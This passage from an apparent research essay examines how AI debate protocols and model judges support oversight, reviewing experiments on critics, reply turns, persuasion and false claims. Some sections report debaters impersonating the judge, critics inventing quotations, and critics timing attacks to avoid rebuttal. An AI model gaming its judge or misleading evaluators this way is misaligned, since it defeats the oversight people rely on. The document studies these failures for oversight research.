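Suppose a model instead asks, "Does 'built' refer to the walls or to the present roof?" This invented question is about a definition, a type of question that Calvo Figueras and Agerri say Walton's templates lack. It is a good question because the mill could have walls from the 1780s and a roof from after 1800. Lund's claim and the evidence from the machine-cut nails would then both be correct, and the verdict would depend on what the debaters mean by the mill's age.

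One way to test whether the model's question is new is to check whether a damaging answer to it would also be a damaging answer to a template question. If Lund dated only the walls, the debater has left out an important qualification, and the second question on the list covers such omissions. Walton's own version, which is about what the expert asserted and whether it implies the conclusion, covers the problem more directly. As an objection to Lund's testimony, the model's question is therefore a template question with specific content. That content is useful because a judge who read only the template might never think of the roof. But the question alone adds no premises, and someone still has to find out which part of the mill Lund dated.

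In a real example from the 2024 study, by contrast, the templates miss a model's objection. A speaker on *Moral Maze* argued that one form of capitalism "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses", so money did not flow into industry. The model's output included the question of how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses". The template questions for cause to effect cover only how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could have interfered. If "sufficient" just means enough to attract investment, the generalisation is true by definition and no other factor needs to interfere, but the argument explains nothing. Neither template question exposes that flaw, so the model's question is a new kind of objection for this scheme. It is less new to Walton's system as a whole, because the list for expert opinion already includes a question about whether a statement is clear.

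## Debate experiments with model judges and shortened transcripts

An experimenter can test whether part of a debate changed the verdict by deleting that part and asking for the verdict again. This is expensive with people because a judge who has read the replies can't forget them, so each version of the transcript needs new judges. If people are right about 80 per cent of the time, an experimenter needs roughly 1,000 verdicts on each version to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. A model can judge every version without remembering the others. Elasky and colleagues estimate that one set of debates on 976 programming problems cost $58 to run, and that leaving out the reply turns cut the cost to $21.

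Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges, which let them test debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as on reading questions. Debate helped most clearly when the judge could not see the text, and results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on reading questions whose text was hidden from the judge, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. They first trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they did this because the model judge in an earlier experiment had accepted a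 lone consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time, which makes almost any other protocol look good by comparison.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges all the information the debaters had. They used programming problems, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and use it to fill in every cell of a new grid correctly. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both speak twice more, and then a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. The gap in ability between debaters and judge can be large. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

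The judge saw each answer in four formats: alone, with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), with the critic's opening, and with the full debate. Each score below is the mean of the judge's F1 on correct answers and its F1 on incorrect ones, which penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8 per cent of the answers were correct, such a judge would be 60.8 per cent accurate but would score only 0.38. The mathematics results come from a June update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge*.

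| Debater, then judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
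| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Maths | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the five original pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in the first three rows and made no detectable difference in the next two. In plain accuracy, the three gains were 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points. They came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The Gemini judge accepted a wrong answer in 18.3 per cent of consultancies and 8.3 per cent of debates, and almost never rejected a correct answer in either.

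The mathematics rows show why debate should also be compared with giving the judge only the answer. Debate beat consultancy for gpt-oss, but the judge did equally well when it saw only the answer. The consultant had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that harm. For the smaller Qwen models, full debate scored lower than the answer alone.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. The judge also had to check what the critic said, for instance by tracing the program on an input, instead of summarising it.

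Claude Opus reviewed how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 88 to 100 per cent of the reviewed cases, in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of cases in consultancy but only 31 per cent in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Seeing a second opinion apparently made these two judges do less of their own checking. No person verified the reviewer's labels, but the gpt-oss judge's drop is too big to dismiss as labelling error.

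The experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three of them and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from either critic.

Results with a different judge support the first condition. When the larger Qwen model replaced the 35B judge on the programming problems, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A stronger judge may find objections on its own that a weaker judge would miss without the debate. A simpler judging prompt also reduced the advantage for the original judge, to 7.3 points.

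The second condition is less well supported. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion ended up within three points of the critic's score. The June update also reports that the Qwen judge's recall on code was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of this drop is because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. Even so, *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that the judge may largely be "rubber stamping" the critic. The reviews, however, found that this judge nearly always did its own checking.

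None of the four formats gives the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons, so the gain could come from the critic's arguments or from a more reliable second opinion. Auditing the arguments by scheme is useful only if they contribute to the gain. More advocacy for answers did not produce the same gain. When a second consultant independently wrote and defended its own answer to the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smallest Qwen judge's fell by 5.6.

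### What the critic's opening contained

According to Elasky and colleagues, the useful openings gave the judge something specific to test. For puzzles, this was a cell or region that broke the rule, and for code, an input that made the program fail. A failing input, like CriticGPT's point about the folder names, is a new premise in a familiar kind of objection.

The complete transcripts of the two main examples are less tidy than the shortened ones. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For *n* nodes, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it printed a tree whose total is 5. A judge that saw only the answer reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3 and rejected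 the program.

The critic, however, had agreed with the proposer throughout. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the 2*n* − 1 limit and noticed that the program might fail for two nodes and a total of 2, but it decided to keep defending its existing position. This reasoning appears in the transcript, and the judge may have taken the idea from there or worked it out alone. The critic also dropped an objection in the puzzle debate. It noticed that one quarter of the proposed grid was a copy of the input, unlike the same quarter in a similar example, but it agreed with the answer anyway. The judge returned to the objection and rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong cells.

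An auditor who recorded only each side's official arguments would find no objection in either debate. The critic had raised and then abandoned the doubts that seem to have mattered.

Critics also invent flaws, and they wrongly rejected a correct answer in 0.8 to 1.7 per cent of the puzzle debates and in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of the programming debates. In one case, the critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program and concluded that it gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Such an objection is easier to make plausible for code than for a puzzle, where the judge can compare the claim with several worked examples.

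### Deleting the reply turns

The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the judge did not see the reply turns. For comparison, the last column shows how often it stayed the same without the consultant's speeches.

| Debater, then judge | Verdicts unchanged without the replies | Verdicts unchanged without the consultant's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 99.2% | 71.7% |
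| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 94.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 80.2% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts were the same with or without the replies. The few that changed were about as likely to become wrong as right. For the smallest Qwen judge, 132 of 988 verdicts changed when the replies were included, mostly from rejecting the answer to accepting it, and its error rate barely changed. A model can judge the same transcript differently on two occasions, so the replies may not have caused some of these changes. For scoring answers, Elasky and colleagues recommend a protocol that uses less compute, with one answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

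The result is weaker evidence against replies than it looks, because the critic was free to agree, and a reply has no dispute to settle when both sides agree. The critic agreed in 68 to 82 per cent of the debates, depending on the pairing. The larger Qwen critic disagreed with about 220 of the 976 programs. If all 36 changed verdicts came from those disputes, replies changed the verdict in 16 per cent of them, which is the maximum possible. The same calculation gives a maximum of 3 per cent for Gemini and 28 per cent for Opus. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the protocol was more a "scaffolded grader" than an adversarial debate, and the paper's authors accepted that it was not adversarial.

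Replies can contain something new even when the verdict doesn't change. In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic identified that input in its last speech but misreported what the program would print. The judge drew up a table crediting the program with a nonexistent special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence. A labeller would correctly mark the critic's reply as new premises, but deleting it would not have changed the verdict.

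### What replies do in training

A deletion test removes speeches from a finished debate to see whether the judge decides differently. In training, each verdict is also a reward, so it affects what the models write next. A reply can therefore matter even if it seldom changes a verdict. Suppose Bob, the critic, stops inventing quotations because he learns that Alice will expose them. Her replies would then change few verdicts, but if they were removed, inventing quotations would help Bob win again. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to scoring answers and make no claim about training.

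Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both Alice, who solves competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who critiques her solutions, with a weaker judge that stayed fixed. Without a critic, Alice learned to write text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90 per cent of her solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With Bob's critique, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then held up, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without the critique. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

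In preliminary runs, letting Alice answer the critique did not help further, but it did help after Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This weaker judge stayed most reliable with a critique and a reply, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. When Alice could reply, she became nearly as accurate as she had with the stronger judge and no reply.

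Their reading of the transcripts suggests a reason. With the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed by making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and this easily fooled the judge. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But Bob kept bluffing, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations, so her replies did not help by making the debate more honest. Kenton and colleagues call the result tentative.

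Knowing the right answer wasn't enough for Bob to persuade the judge of it. He learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

An additional turn can also give a debater a new way to cheat. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training in which the critic always spoke last. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the weak judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked right, then condemn it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer respond. Its criticism was mostly emphatic claims that the solution was incomplete. These results come from a single training run per protocol, though Kenton and colleagues found similar nitpicking.

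Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* approximates training without changing any model. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then calculated which solutions would win as the players chose more carefully among their options. Picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on some programming problems, and adding a critique corrected this. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming and on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing critiques more carefully made little difference in any of the three.

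The judge in that experiment gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first, so it was more like the weakened judge than the standard one. Together these results suggest that replies help most when the judge can't check a critique itself. This is still a hypothesis, because the Arcadia experiment covered only 28 problems and the smallest Qwen judge in the deletion test gained nothing from replies despite being weak.

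### Debaters argue more persuasively for what they believe

All these experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a debater may believe the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently across rewordings, and had the models argue both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four models won more often when defending what they believed.

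Another model, GPT-5, then compared arguments that the same debater made for and against its own view. It generally rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The higher-rated arguments therefore tended to come from the side that lost more often, which is a reason for auditors to be cautious about using a model's quality ratings in place of verdicts.

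The judge's own opinion may explain both findings. In simultaneous debates, it picked the same side of a question about 84 per cent of the time, whoever was arguing. If models trained on similar text share many opinions, a debater defending its own belief is often arguing for the side the judge already favours. These questions also have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that the truth is easier to defend.

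### How far the results bear on people

Some of these results are useful even if they don't generalize to people. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer might well use last year's model to judge this year's, and experiments with model judges would then test the setup actually in use. The evidence is less direct for human judges, and the October 2026 experiment with 507 people is a reason for caution because its debates helped people but not most models.

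Unlike a human judge, a model judge can share training with the critic, and in the deletion tests the two always came from the same model family. A judge may find such a critic easy to follow, but both may miss the same mistakes, while a person would probably miss different ones.

Speaking order can also bias a model judge. In Carro and colleagues' debates with alternating turns, the model judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of six match-ups. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that when the proposer and critic spoke at the same time, the judge always saw the critic's speech second. Some of the critic's influence may therefore come from its position. Recchia and colleagues found that people have biases too, but these may not include favouring the second speaker.

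People are also more likely than model judges to lose track of a point, as some judges did in Michael and colleagues' story debates. Restating a point may therefore help them even if it doesn't help a model that is given the whole transcript.

The deletion tests also used tasks where the judge could see everything and, with enough skill, check the critic's first objection immediately. In the hidden-text setting, deleting the replies would remove quotations as well as arguments, so many more verdicts might change.

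## Persuasion experiments on repeated and varied arguments

Psychologists were studying whether repeating a point makes it more persuasive long before anyone proposed AI debate. Their experiments change a message in three main ways, which correspond to what a later turn can add to a debate.

| Change to the message | What it adds in a debate | Example from the Calder debate |
|---|---|---|
| The same message again | Restatement | Lund's date in other words |
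| More arguments of the same kind | New premises | Okafor's date, if he did his own work |
| A different kind of argument | New scheme | The machine-cut nails |

Most of these experiments measure how much people agree with a proposal, such as a new university exam. Few such proposals have a right answer, so a rise in agreement shows that a message persuaded people, but not that it improved their judgement.

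### Hearing the same message again

In the best-known experiments on repetition, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students a message up to five times in a row. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of their second experiment, reports that 193 students listened to a case for increasing university funding. One version promised better materials and services with no rise in tuition fees, and the other said fees would have to rise by $70 a quarter. The students heard their version one, three or five times, then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and listed their thoughts and every argument they could remember.

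With both versions, agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but lower again after five. The number of arguments a student remembered had almost no correlation with agreement, so the students hadn't changed their minds just by learning the message better. As repetitions increased, their critical thoughts fell and then rose, while irrelevant thoughts kept rising. Cacioppo and Petty's explanation is that a little repetition gives listeners time to see the force of a good argument, but more repetition bores or irritates them.

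The experiment tested only one, three and five hearings, so the turning point could lie anywhere from two to four. Schumann and colleagues (1990), who studied repeated advertisements, cite other advertising research with the same general pattern, in which repetition helped at first and then lost its effect.

On the Bayesian account, a restatement should add nothing for a judge who has already taken in the argument. The students may not have taken it in fully the first time, so part of the gain from repetition may have come from understanding the argument better.

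Repetition can also make people less careful. Claypool and co-workers describe an experiment by Garcia-Marques and Mackie in which people received a message about acid rain between one and five times, and examined it less closely when it was familiar. To explain the conflict with earlier results, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues varied how much the topic mattered to the reader in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (2004). Repetition made readers better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when the topic mattered to them, and worse when it didn't. A judge who is paid for accuracy has some reason to read carefully, but a rater who is tired after many transcripts may be more like the uninterested readers.

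Repeating an argument can also influence the person making it. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a group stated their views on an issue and how often they heard the others' views. Stating a view repeatedly made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members took up each other's arguments. This may help explain why Carro and colleagues' judges became more confident but not more accurate after discussing a debate.

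### Repetition makes factual statements seem true

The illusory truth effect is closer to what happens in debate, because it concerns judgements of fact. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, including the false ones. Many later experiments have found the same effect. In a preregistered 2021 replication, it was still detectable after a month, though much weaker than after a few minutes.

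The effect of repetition seems to be strongest when the wording is identical, probably because a familiar sentence is easier to read and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A claim restated in different words should therefore gain less credibility than one repeated verbatim. An auditor who uses embeddings to find paraphrases should also record exact repetition, since it may affect the judge more.

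Roggeveen and Johar compare this explanation with a second one, in which people attribute a repeated statement to several sources and so think it has more support. A judge would make a similar mistake by treating Okafor as an independent expert when he had copied Lund's date.

In 1981, Harkins and Petty tested the effect of multiple sources by having students hear one or three arguments from one or three speakers. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded them most, while three speakers who gave the same argument did no better than one speaker. In later work, this advantage appeared only when the experimenters described the speakers as independent or as having different perspectives. People therefore discount sources that seem to depend on each other, but they have to know about the dependence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

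### More arguments

A reader given more arguments may be persuaded by their content or simply by their number. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) explain the second possibility in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. If the strong cases people have seen were usually long, they may learn to treat length as a sign of strength, without assessing what the message says.

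Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied the number and quality of arguments separately. Students read three or nine arguments for a compulsory final-year exam, either all strong or all weak. Some students believed that the exam might apply to them, while others believed that it was years away. The number of arguments had more effect on students who thought the exam was years away, and the quality had more effect on those who thought they might have to take it. In a pilot study, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among students who thought the exam was years away, but not among the others.

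In Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, readers saw two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Those who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likeability made no difference to them. The number of arguments affected only these involved readers, whereas Petty and Cacioppo found that it mattered most to uninvolved readers. Casual readers may notice an increase from two arguments to six less than Petty and Cacioppo's increase from three to nine. In both experiments, readers with something at stake responded to good additional arguments.

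Adding weak arguments can also make a message less persuasive. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgement. Early attempts to find a similar effect in persuasion gave conflicting results. A later experiment, again about a final-year exam, varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately and found that weak ones reduced the message's effect. Readers' listed thoughts suggested that they were combining favourable reactions to the strong arguments with unfavourable reactions to the weak ones. In the Calder debate, the appeal to local belief might therefore hurt the early side, even though it adds a scheme.

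These results are weaker evidence about soundness than they seem. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people consider it. An argument could meet that definition and still be fallacious. The finding that careful readers prefer strong arguments therefore follows partly from the definition.

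Findings on argument quality also have a mixed replication record. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project failed to reproduce a related finding, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Later, nine laboratories found the effect using a revised procedure, but it was small.

### New arguments in group discussion

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive-arguments theory in the 1970s to explain group polarization, the tendency of people who lean the same way to become more extreme after talking to each other. In this theory, every issue has a pool of possible arguments, each person knows only some of them, and discussion changes a person's mind by supplying good arguments that are new to that person.

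Suppose three people each think the Calder mill is probably early. If all three rely on Lund, none of them hears a new reason, so the discussion shouldn't change their opinions. If one relies on Lund, another on an old map and the third on the style of the windows, each hears two new reasons and should become more confident. Both groups start with the same opinions, so counting who believes what wouldn't predict the difference.

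In *Novel argumentation and attitude change* (1978), Vinokur and Burnstein, who proposed the theory, treated polarization as a product of an argument's novelty and validity. Both are needed, since a new argument should not change people's attitudes if they don't accept it as valid.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested persuasive-arguments theory against a rival account, in which people shift to compare well with others on their side. Two experiments put 455 students into groups containing two opposed camps. The rival account predicted that the camps would move further apart, while persuasive-arguments theory predicted that they would move closer because each would hear reasons it lacked. The camps moved much closer, especially on less popular topics, where people presumably knew fewer of the arguments beforehand.

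A more recent test, *Silent minority* (2017), did not support the theory's premise that new points are more persuasive. Participants read nine pieces of information about Donald Trump, three favourable and six unfavourable, and then joined an online chat in which most people disliked him. Confederates of the experimenters raised either the points the participants had just read or new ones. Opinions of Trump may be unusually hard to shift with one more fact, so the result limits the theory but does not refute it. Brauer and colleagues' finding complicates the theory further, because it suggests that repetition causes some of the polarization that the theory attributes to new arguments.

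### Changing the kind of argument

Few experiments change the kind of argument while keeping the claim the same. Hans Hoeken did this in 2001 by supporting a claim with a statistic, an anecdote or a causal explanation. The statistic was the most persuasive, and the causal explanation did no better than the anecdote. Hoeken and Jos Hornikx later compared experts speaking within their field with experts speaking outside it. Dutch readers found the relevant experts more persuasive, while French readers made little distinction. The late side's objection that Lund has studied only medieval churches might therefore persuade some judges more than others, even though the flaw is the same.

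Even these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the scheme. Readers who get a statistic also get more evidence than readers who get an anecdote, because a statistic covers many cases instead of one.

It is easier to keep the scheme and change the content. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken used arguments about the effects of a proposed policy, which a labeller would call arguments from consequences. They separately varied how desirable the effects were and how well the text supported the claim that the effects would happen. Texts with more desirable effects were more persuasive. All the texts used the same scheme, so counting schemes would not have distinguished the more persuasive texts from the less persuasive ones.

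Schumann and colleagues compared repeated advertisements that varied only in appearance with ones that varied in what they said about the product. Varying the content worked better on people with a reason to care about the product, and varying the appearance worked better on people without one. If judges behave the same way, an attentive judge will gain more from new premises than from a rewording of the same argument, while an inattentive judge may respond to the rewording.

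Evidence on combinations of strategies comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, so half the sample was successful by design. A model labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility.

Replies that used all three appeals succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for those that used only emotion and 30.8 per cent for those that used only credibility. The last figure is very unreliable, since such replies made up 0.2 per cent of the data and the percentage is consistent with four successes out of 13. The advantage of combining appeals has stronger statistical support, but it may have little to do with variety, because longer replies succeeded more often and a reply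 needs space to make three kinds of appeal.

Eight models then role-played the original posters and judged whether each reply would change their view. They agreed only slightly with the real posters (kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that weren't in the original post, while models were less likely to. New wording is a rough measure of novelty, but the result gives an auditor reason to doubt that a model judge will respond to new material as a person would.

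### Facts in conversations with AI

Recent experiments with AI persuaders are far larger than the classic ones and allow a closer look at new premises. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to models that tried to persuade them of a political position. The experimenters randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, holding a long sympathetic conversation (deep canvassing), and supplying facts and evidence.

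Supplying facts worked best, moving agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

The experimenters assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so the 0.3 figure is correlational. The correlation was strong on average (0.76), but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The eight strategies also don't correspond to argumentation schemes. A speech full of facts might contain ten examples, or mix examples, expert opinions and predictions of consequences. The study shows the value of supplying more facts, but not whether varying the kinds of argument adds anything.

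*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with skilled human persuaders. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved agreement, relative to a conversation on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
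| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. People also said they learned less and found the arguments weaker, while their enjoyment ratings fell only about half as much.

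Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down model made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching had raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three claims per conversation to between four and five.

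Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the second is right, variety should help, and a debater who tries several schemes may persuade a judge whom ten examples would not. If the third is right, even poor claims will help. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by fixing the number of claims and varying the number of schemes, but existing experiments don't do this.

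The effects also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An oversight judge usually gives a verdict straight after the debate, so the immediate effect matters more in oversight than in an election.

### Eight weeks of brief mentions

None of these conversations tests the effect of meeting an argument repeatedly in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for ordinary use and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject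 at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median number of words in sentences naming basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The participants had too little repetition to conclude that repetition doesn't work. Four in ten never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in an average of 3.0 conversations with people it was steering towards basic income, and 1.8 with people it was steering away. At 54 words a conversation, that is roughly 160 and 100 words over eight weeks, less than the single open conversation contained.

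More exposure didn't seem to help either. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would get. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the covert arguments were no more effective on them. The groups differed by only about one conversation, though, and the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest benefit from more exposure.

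Timing explains some of the gap between covert and open persuasion. The experimenters measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the overall covert effect but far below the 0.36 for open conversation. People ended up in this group because of what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

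The more important difference may be that an open conversation lets a person raise doubts and get answers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. The conversations were also longer and could contain more facts, so not all of this gain comes from answering the person. But the result fits the idea that an argument works better when it addresses what the listener is thinking.

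### Persuasive claims and true claims

Persuading people with more facts helps oversight only if the facts are true. Emphasising facts was the most persuasive strategy in the 2025 experiments, but it also produced more false claims. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model trying to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones. False claims didn't make the models less persuasive either, so this result is only slightly reassuring for listeners.

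In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader gave them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones.

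An auditor who counts new premises without checking them would make the same mistake as these listeners. If a debater added five false claims under a familiar scheme, the auditor would count five useful contributions. In the hidden-text experiments, software verified the quotations but could not verify what the debaters inferred from them.

None of these conversations included an opponent who could point out a false claim. Even in a debate, the opponent needs enough space to do so. Showing why a claim is false often takes many more words than making it, so an opponent facing 37 claims may leave most of them unanswered. The experiment with the slowed-down model suggests that strict word limits reduce the advantage of volume. They would also leave the opponent with fewer claims to check.

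## How to audit a debate by scheme: a worked example

An auditor first labels the transcript, then runs an experiment in which different judges read different versions of the debate.

### Labelling the transcript

The labelling has four steps:

1. Split the transcript into arguments. An argument is a claim with one reason for it, or an objection to an earlier argument.
2. Label each argument with a scheme from a fixed list, or with "none of these". For an objection, record which argument it attacks and which critical question it presses.
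3. Match each later argument to the earlier ones closest to it in meaning.
4. Sort each later argument into new scheme, new premises or restatement.

Software can do much of the splitting. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* used a model to extract each argument's claim, evidence and warrant (the link between the two) into separate fields. An auditor needs the evidence field because arguments that cite different experts for the same date differ only in that field.

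The prompt in *R-Debater* is a useful model for labelling. It forbids invented scheme names and asks for a reason of at most 40 words that cites the speech. A person can check such a reason quickly, though a wrong label may still come with a fluent reason. To label objections, the labeller also needs the critical questions. Favero and colleagues list several for the argument from popular opinion, including whether the majority has reliable evidence for its belief. An objection that the people of Calder are only repeating what they once heard would raise that question.

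Software can suggest the closest earlier arguments, but a person should decide whether the new argument restates one of them, because similarity scores agree poorly with human judgement. When an objection adds a fact, the auditor files the objection as new premises under the scheme it attacks, as in the short Calder debate.

### A debate of 24 arguments

Suppose two models debate the age of the Calder mill again, at greater length. In this version Okafor has done his own survey. Each side opens with four arguments.

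| | Side | Opening argument | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Lund dates the mill to the 1780s. | Expert opinion |
| 2 | Early | A stone above the door bears the date 1786. | Sign |
| 3 | Early | People in Calder have always believed that the mill is older than 1800. | Popular opinion |
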